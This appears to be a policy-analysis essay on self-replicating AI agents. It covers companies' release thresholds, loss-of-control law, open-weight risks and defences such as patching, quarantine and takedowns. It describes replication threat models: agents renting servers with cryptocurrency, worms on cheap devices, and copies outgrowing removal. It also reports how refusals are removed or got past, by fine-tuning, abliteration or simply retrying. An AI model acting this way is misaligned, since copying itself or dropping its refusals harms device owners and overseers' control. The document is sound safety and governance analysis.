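Air and colleagues, whose own tests found rapidly rising success rates, point out that Anthropic and OpenAI dropped replication as a condition for release. The dates only partly support this criticism. OpenAI's change and Anthropic's first change both came before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and that model succeeded in only 6% of its runs. But Anthropic removed the checkpoint in February 2026, the same month it released Opus 4.6, which succeeded in 81%. The companies had a reasonable case for relaxing a crude threshold when the ability was weak, but a weaker one for not replacing it with a better threshold as the ability improved.

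*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* makes a related criticism of the 2024 version, that it doesn't mention self-exfiltration apart from a parenthetical remark that replication may deserve attention. The earlier policy aimed for "containment", which includes keeping a model from escaping, while the new one aimed only to prevent theft.

The main reply is that broader thresholds cover the same danger. Google argued this when it removed its own threshold. Whether they do depends on how the replication happens.

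The reply works fairly well when an agent working inside an AI company starts unauthorised copies of itself, because Anthropic's sabotage threshold and Google's stealth threshold both concern agents with this kind of access. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that the threats behind its AI research threshold generally involved sabotage inside the company, not theft of the weights. But an agent that starts one extra copy to finish a job may not be committing sabotage on the scale the policy describes.

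Company policies cover a worm built by a criminal less well. OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity covers models that can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automatically find and exploit flaws that matter in practice. A model that can break only into badly maintained machines might meet neither criterion, even though those are the machines a worm needs to spread. Anthropic's current policy has no separate threshold for hacking.

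The largest gap concerns an agent that earns money and rents its servers. OpenAI's replication category covers severe harm that a model causes by surviving, copying itself, acquiring resources and breaking the law, without using abilities from the tracked categories. OpenAI's tracked thresholds therefore exclude this harm by definition. The gap may not matter much yet, since Opus 4.7 earned nothing in METR's test, but OpenAI has no release threshold that would take effect when models get better at earning money.

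The research thresholds can also take effect late, so a model can be good at replication tasks well before they apply. Anthropic (2026) determined in February that Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research. But it found this threshold increasingly hard to rule out, and it published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway.

Anthropic considers its current research threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly helped to double the overall pace of progress. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if better algorithms and more computing normally gave a ninefold gain each year, the gain in one year would have to be about 81-fold (9 × 9). In July, Anthropic clarified that the second condition would not be met if AI sped up research but other factors slowed it, leaving the overall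 pace unchanged. Agents could therefore be doing a large share of the research without crossing the threshold.

Anthropic nevertheless announced in a securities filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. At this level it plans, among other measures, to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour. The logs would help find an unauthorised copy inside Anthropic, but would not help with a customer's agent copying itself elsewhere.

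OpenAI's thresholds have a different weakness, which is that a model that reaches High in self-improvement triggers only security controls. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, objects that only the cybersecurity category triggers safeguards against misaligned models. This is true of the main thresholds, but the entry on long-range autonomy adds a requirement. If a model with that capability also reaches High in any tracked category, OpenAI must write a report on its safeguards against misalignment.

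All three companies also take their competitors' behavior into account. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but only if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Google treats the existence of similar, poorly protected models as evidence that its own release adds little risk. Anthropic says it can't unconditionally follow its own industry-wide recommendations if others don't. Since open-weight models can already copy themselves in laboratory tests, any of these companies could argue that one more capable agent makes little difference. This may be true of each release, but the total risk can still grow if every developer reasons this way.

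### Releases that someone actually restricted

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release because of concerns about hacking. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, describes the model as able to find more than ten thousand flaws in networks that people believed were highly secure. Replication was not the stated reason, but a model this good at breaking into computers would also make a more dangerous worm.

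Withholding a model keeps it from most malicious customers, but the developer's staff and selected outsiders can still run it, as could the contractors who got hold of a key. Withholding also does little about a rogue deployment inside the company, where agents may have more access than any customer's agent would.

In June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest leading models. Goldstein, writing within days of the order while the dispute was still going on, reported that the department cited national security concerns without defining them, so the order is not evidence that officials were worried about autonomy. Britain's AI Security Institute was running Mythos 5 by the last week of July. If that was one of the two models, the government must have lifted the order or made an exception by then.

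A rule based on nationality is poorly suited to preventing replication. An American customer's agent can send copies of itself to servers abroad, and an agent that exceeds its instructions can do so regardless of its user's nationality.

Companies also restrict some abilities to vetted users. In October 2024, Anthropic planned to relax its safeguards for partners after checking how trustworthy they were and how beneficial their work would be. Vetting works for biology because most customers never need the blocked material. It is harder to apply to long-horizon autonomy because every buyer of a coding agent wants that ability. Vetting also protects more against users with bad intentions than against overzealous agents. The incidents of July 2026 happened during security tests run by Anthropic's partners and a government institute, all of which would pass almost any vetting.

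### Evaluators with employee-like access

Outsiders can test what a released model knows about pathogens, but they can't see which permissions a company gives its internal agents or whether anyone checks the alarms. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six METR staff had received employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

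Evaluations from inside the company should improve on reviews like the one by Jurkovic and colleagues, who had only Anthropic's internal report to work from. An evaluator there could check, for example, whether a job without a known owner actually raises an alarm. But the evaluators can't stop a release, because under Anthropic's policy the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision.

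Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model past the AI research threshold and is too heavily redacted for readers to judge its conclusions. Reviewing organisations cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the company asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. Google has not gone as far. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment, describes the April update as an improvement but finds that the framework still relies on Google's own judgement, with limited outside accountability.

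### Loss of control in law

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a way to meet similar duties under the EU's AI Act. *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a template for complying with the code, lists loss of control as one of four main risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and harmful manipulation.

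OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy both sets of rules, and it combines their definitions of loss of control. The framework uses the European wording, which covers being unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It adds from the Californian law a model evading its developer's or user's control, or acting autonomously in ways that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did them.

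These definitions describe outcomes, so they could apply to an agent that rents its servers as well as to a worm that steals them. They also cover smaller disasters than OpenAI's own policy, the *Preparedness Framework*. The *Frontier Governance Framework* includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident, while the *Preparedness Framework* sets its threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

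A developer still has to decide which abilities make such an outcome likely. OpenAI uses three tiers, which it calls exploratory except where they cover self-improvement. A model in the first tier reliably completes complex tasks but falls short of experts. In the second, it matches an expert on long projects and can reliably evade detection. In the third, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, can operate without being reliably detected, and can acquire resources while people are trying to stop it. The third tier therefore brings back something close to replication, but combines it with abilities far beyond those of the small models that have already copied themselves between servers.

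The proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go much further than SB 53 and the European code, which mainly require companies to assess and manage risks. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026, and it has not become law. It would pause advanced AI development and outlaw both superintelligent AI and systems with any of the traits it lists as "precursors", so its list of traits would matter far more than it would in a law about managing risks. The magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI systems that people already use. Casar has since made a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

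### Rules that also cover the booking agent

Every rule based on general ability has the problem that Reason raised. A law restricting any model that can rent a server, install unfamiliar software on it and keep it running would cover most of the work of replication, but also the theatre's booking agent and almost every coding agent on sale. Lawmakers would have to either exempt so many products that the rule would restrict very little or ban a large part of the industry.

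Raising the threshold avoids this but delays the protection, as happened with Opus 4.6 and the AI research threshold. Adding a second condition, such as skill at evading oversight, separates dangerous systems from ordinary ones more precisely, but it also makes the rule depend on tests that a model may recognise as tests. A developer could then sell a highly capable agent because its tests had failed to show that the agent could evade oversight.

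A rule can also depend on what the system has access to. Anthropic's sabotage threshold partly does this, because it applies only to systems with extensive access to sensitive assets. Under such a rule, the same model could build a theatre's booking page without special restrictions but face strict ones when it helped to train its successor. An inspector can also check an agent's permissions more easily than its intentions. But this kind of rule works only if someone controls the agent's access and is willing to follow the law, so it would not stop a criminal who runs a downloaded model on a rented server.

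## What protection is left once a model's weights are public?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer watch how people use the model, close their accounts or take the model back. The remaining protection comes from what the model never learned and from the defences of the computers it might spread to.

### What a download leaves behind

Suppose two criminals each want to release an agent that copies itself. One pays to use a closed model, whose weights the company keeps private. The other downloads an open-weight model and runs it on a rented server. The table shows the safeguards each would face.

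| Safeguard | Closed model | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The supplier can compare sessions and read the model's reasoning | Only the person running the model sees what it does |
| Account bans | The supplier can close the account | There is no account to close |
| Access limits | The supplier can choose its customers or withdraw the model | Anyone can run the model and pass it on |
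| Refusals | The criminal has to find wording the model accepts | Retraining can remove them |
| Filtered knowledge | Missing | Missing until someone restores it |

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that these losses are permanent. A developer that has kept a model's weights private can still withdraw it. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, reports that Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every user within hours of a US Commerce Department order in June 2026. About two weeks later, the government let roughly 100 vetted American organisations use Mythos 5 again. In the same month, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as a free download, and no government order could recall the copies people had already made.

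A model trained to refuse some requests will still refuse them after its weights are released, but anyone with the weights can remove this behavior by fine-tuning. Another method, abliteration, finds the internal activity associated with refusing and suppresses it. Sometimes neither method is necessary. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

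Data filtering is the only safeguard in the table that still works after someone downloads the model, but it is poorly suited to preventing replication. Someone who wants to restore filtered virology knowledge has to find the documents and retrain the model, whereas a model that can maintain software already has nearly everything it needs to copy itself. A self-copying agent could also keep doing harm after the person who released it had gone to prison, while a model's instructions for making a pathogen do no harm until a person acts on them.

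### How capable the open models are

GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, downloaded the model and tested it on its own servers. It rated GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

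| CAISI test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
| Rewriting software tools in another language | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| Building attacks on part of the Chrome browser | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |

GLM-5.2 is about as good as the closed models at answering science questions but much worse at building things that work, which is most of what replication involves. CAISI also found it significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 at software engineering. Opus 4.6 did well in the Palisade replication tests. GLM-5.2 might too, because its hacking ability is similar, but its weaker software engineering would make the installation stage harder.

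According to the headline of Sivesind's article, GLM-5.2 had matched Mythos at finding bugs. But the article's independent figures cover one type of website flaw and compare GLM-5.2 (about 39%) with Claude Code (32% to 37%). CAISI's results show a wide gap between GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview in turning flaws into working attacks.

CAISI's results on refusals match the pattern in the replication tests. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused in 10 tasks that asked it to build an attack step by step without stating a malicious purpose. CAISI did not remove the model's refusals, so it treats these results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

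In AISI's hacking tests, GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. It may not have narrowed as much in other abilities, since techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* gives AISI's December 2025 estimate across abilities as four to eight months. If the four-to-seven-month lag also applied to replication, an open model would have matched Opus 4.6's Palisade result between June and September 2026. This estimate is rough, because AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking tests. AISI also doesn't know whether open models will repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview made. Both governments' assessments predate the planned release of weights for Kimi K3, another leading model.

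The best open models are also too large to spread easily. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, so at one byte per parameter its weights take up 744 gigabytes. They would fill the memory of 186 of the television boxes that Anthropic tested. A worm is more likely to carry a smaller, less capable model.

Testing before release matters more for an open model, because the developer can't withdraw the model if a later test goes badly. It is unclear how many open-weight developers test for replication. CAISI says Z.ai reported no results for hacking, agent security or safeguards, and CAISI's own assessment doesn't cover replication. Suitable tests exist. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes a new scenario that tests whether an agent replicates itself when an automated process keeps scaling down the services it has deployed.

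### How a population of copies might support itself

In 2024 METR described a threat called "rogue replication", in which AI agents spread and operate outside human control. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which draws on METR's work, lists much the same abilities as the 2023 definition: getting resources, making copies and adapting. With an open-weight model, this threat doesn't depend on anyone stealing the weights first.

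Earning money looks like the hardest part for agents that rent their computers. *Self-Sovereign Agent* cites an agent that earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. It also cites a different model that costs about a dollar an hour to run, or $168 a week. An agent with that income and running cost would have about $32 a week left, before paying for a server or failed attempts. If each new copy needed a week's running costs in advance, the agent would have to save for more than five weeks to make one. A thousand copies publishing similar blogs would also compete for the same readers.

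Other evidence also suggests that such an agent would struggle to earn money. *Self-Sovereign Agent* reports a success rate of 2.5% on realistic freelance projects, and Opus 4.7 earned nothing in METR's test. Fraud might pay better, but victims and banks would have a reason to investigate.

Spending money is easier to automate. An agent can hold cryptocurrency without proving its identity, and some companies accept it as payment for AI services and servers. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes a network of programs that starts from one node launched by a person and expands by paying for more servers. The researchers ran its code against replicas of the Bitcoin network and a market for rented servers. If copies share one wallet, anyone who gains control of it can cut off their funds. With separate wallets this can't happen, but each copy has to earn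 enough to cover its own expenses.

A worm avoids these costs but has to survive attempts by the owners of infected computers to remove it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* argues that copies better at avoiding detection would outcompete the others, as in natural selection. Such selection requires the copies to differ. Copies with the same weights and instructions would make many of the same mistakes, so improvement would have to come from notes passed between copies, changes to the harness or further training.

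*The AI Risk Spectrum* also cites an estimate that autonomous replication would require the ability to complete tasks lasting weeks. At the time, GPT-5 could complete tasks of about two hours and 17 minutes with a 50% success rate. The Palisade chain showed that copying between badly defended machines doesn't require the ability to complete such long tasks, though surviving for months might.

Watkins, an expert quoted by Live Science, considers human attackers a more immediate worry than rogue systems on the internet. Air and colleagues likewise say that an agent acting on its own initiative faces extra barriers. Open weights make the two threats harder to separate, because a criminal can give an agent its first server, instructions and some money, then lose control of what it does next.

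### Copying against removal

If a population of copies doubles every four days when nobody interferes, defenders would have to remove copies at a continuous rate of about 17% a day (ln 2 / 4 ≈ 0.173) to stop it from growing. Without removals, the population would be about 19% larger after a full day, because new copies also start copying.

If defenders remove copies at a continuous rate of 10% a day, the population grows at about 7.3% a day and doubles about every 9.5 days (ln 2 / 0.073). At 20%, it shrinks by about 2.7% a day and halves in about 26 days. The table starts with 1,000 copies.

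| Removal rate per day | Effect on the population | Copies after 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | Doubles every 4 days | About 33 million |
| 10% | Doubles every 9.5 days | About 81,000 |
| 17.3% | Stays the same | 1,000 |
| 20% | Halves every 26 days | About 200 |
| 30% | Halves every 5.5 days | Probably none |

Removing 10% of copies a day keeps the population far smaller, but it still grows. To stop the growth, defenders would have to remove half of any group of copies within four days.

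The four-day figure is an assumption, but it is consistent with Zhou and Freeman's forecast for small models on cheap devices. The security firm Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026) reports that Zhou and Freeman estimated it would take 28 to 51 hours to prepare a device to run a 9-billion-parameter model and 71 to 150 hours for a 26-billion-parameter one. Failed attempts would slow the spread further. Server worms could spread much faster, as the Palisade chain did, as long as suitable machines were available.

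The calculation also assumes that there are always more machines to infect, that every copy is equally easy to remove, and that cleaned machines stay clean. Without removal, the population would reach 33 million, over 16 times the two million devices in the Kimwolf network, so it would probably run short of machines first. Some copies would be much harder to find than others, and these would remain after the easy ones were removed. To keep removing 10% of copies a day, defenders would have to clean about 100 machines a day when there are 1,000 copies, but about 100,000 a day when there are a million.

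Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, develop a similar model that includes cooperation between agents. If agents work separately, a population of any size grows when each agent's chance of success, multiplied by the number of agents it adds when it succeeds, exceeds the fraction of agents lost over the same period. If agents share discoveries, a larger group may succeed more often, so a population that would shrink when small could grow when large.

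For example, suppose each success adds two agents for each existing agent, and 10% of agents disappear in each period. The population needs a success rate above 5% (0.10 / 2) to grow. Ten agents that succeed 3% of the time would die out, but a thousand cooperating agents that succeed 6% of the time would spread, even though no individual agent had improved. In this case, a takedown wouldn't need to find every copy, because a population pushed below the critical size would shrink on its own.

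Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy theory and don't use it to make precise predictions. It assumes the fraction lost stays constant, but a large population might attract more attention and lose a larger fraction of its agents. Still, it gives a reason not to rely on tests of a few agents, because a small group could die out in the laboratory even if a larger one would grow.

### Defences on other people's computers

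When developers can't control a model, people who never chose to use it have to do much of the work of stopping it. They have fought self-copying programs before, with mixed results.

Patching closes the flaws a worm uses to get in, but only on machines whose owners install the patch. In March 2017, Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows. Two months later, the WannaCry worm used that flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers. An agent can read about a new flaw as soon as its details are public, as the worm built by Guan and colleagues did, so owners may have less time to patch than they did in 2017.

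Cheap home devices are harder to protect because many never get patches. In 2016 the Mirai worm took over cameras and routers by trying about 60 combinations of factory-set usernames and passwords. One of its creators then published the code, and other criminals were still making new versions after the creators pleaded guilty in 2017. Arresting someone who released a self-copying agent would likewise not stop others from making new versions of it. Britain has since banned easily guessed default passwords on new consumer devices, which blocks Mirai's method. But the law doesn't cover old devices, and sellers of unbranded television boxes may ignore it.

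Dividing a network limits how far an intruder can get, but it protects the network's owner better than it protects anyone else. Suppose the theatre has a cheap television box in its lobby, on the same network as its booking computer. If a worm infects the box, it can try to attack that computer. Putting the box on a separate guest network would prevent this, but the box could still attack strangers' devices over the internet unless the theatre also blocked outgoing connections.

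Internet providers are better placed to protect strangers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*, reports that providers could look for large files passing between devices that don't normally communicate, and quarantine infected customers. Each copy would probably take a day or more, giving providers time to act. Red Code also suggests decoy devices that attract worms so that defenders can study them. But a worm could download its model from a public website instead of sending it between devices, and this would look like any other download. Quarantine also disrupts customers' work, since the theatre couldn't take bookings until somebody cleaned the box in its lobby.

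Cloud providers can check customers' identities, which would make it harder for agents to rent servers. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American providers to verify the identities of their foreign customers. The checks would have to be common to work well, because an agent needs only one suitable provider that doesn't check. An agent could also use a stolen account or pay a person to open an account for it.

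Coordinated takedowns work best against infected networks that are controlled centrally. In January 2021, police from several countries seized the servers that controlled Emotet, a large network of infected computers, and shut it down. Criminals had revived it by November. AI copies that each run their own model would have no such servers to seize. However, in many designs the copies would still share something investigators could go after, such as a wallet, a list of targets or a larger model running elsewhere.

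International action also depends on knowing who is responsible. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, participants playing senior American officials found they needed to attribute the attack before they could shape an international response. Attribution could be especially hard with an open-weight model, because the model file doesn't show who launched it.

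Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers last resorts against a globally distributed AI that threatens a catastrophe. One is to detonate nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics on the ground. Damaging electronics across a tenth of the world's land might take about 150 detonations, and other nuclear powers could mistake them for an attack. Another is to shut down the internet, which would be technically difficult and would disrupt essential services. A third is to build AI programs that hunt other AI, but these are speculative and could themselves get out of control. Vermeer concludes that none of these options is likely to be reliable, so preventing such a situation is most important.

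These extreme measures would make no sense against a slow worm on television boxes. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) reports that, for that kind of threat, Anthropic recommends making systems harder to infect while preparing for replicators that are "here to stay". Societies already live with ordinary botnets (networks of infected devices), but a botnet whose copies can solve new problems might be harder to keep at a tolerable level.

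### The case for publishing weights

Open-weight models have benefits that closed models can't fully match. A hospital could run one on its own computers without sending patients' records to an AI company. Users can adapt the model to their work, and no supplier can change or withdraw it. AISI lists these advantages alongside the risks, and its researchers use open weights for some of their safety work.

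Much of the evidence on replication also comes from open models, including the Fudan, Palisade and Anthropic device tests. Outsiders can't test whether a closed model can install its own weights, and they can't retrain it to see how easily its safeguards can be removed. If companies published no weights, the public would know less about how close models are to replicating on their own.

Defenders also benefit from open weights. According to Sivesind, organisations with early access to Mythos were using it to find serious flaws, but the June shutdown cut off their access with almost no notice. A security team that had downloaded GLM-5.2 could have kept working. Open models can also be much cheaper. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At those prices, a small company could afford to test its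 defences more often, though attackers would also pay less.

These benefits don't require every developer to publish its most capable model immediately. A developer could test for replication, give security teams access first and publish the weights months later. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as this kind of preparation time. Four to seven months may be long enough to fix a flaw in a browser that updates itself, but it is far too short to replace millions of television boxes that never get updates.
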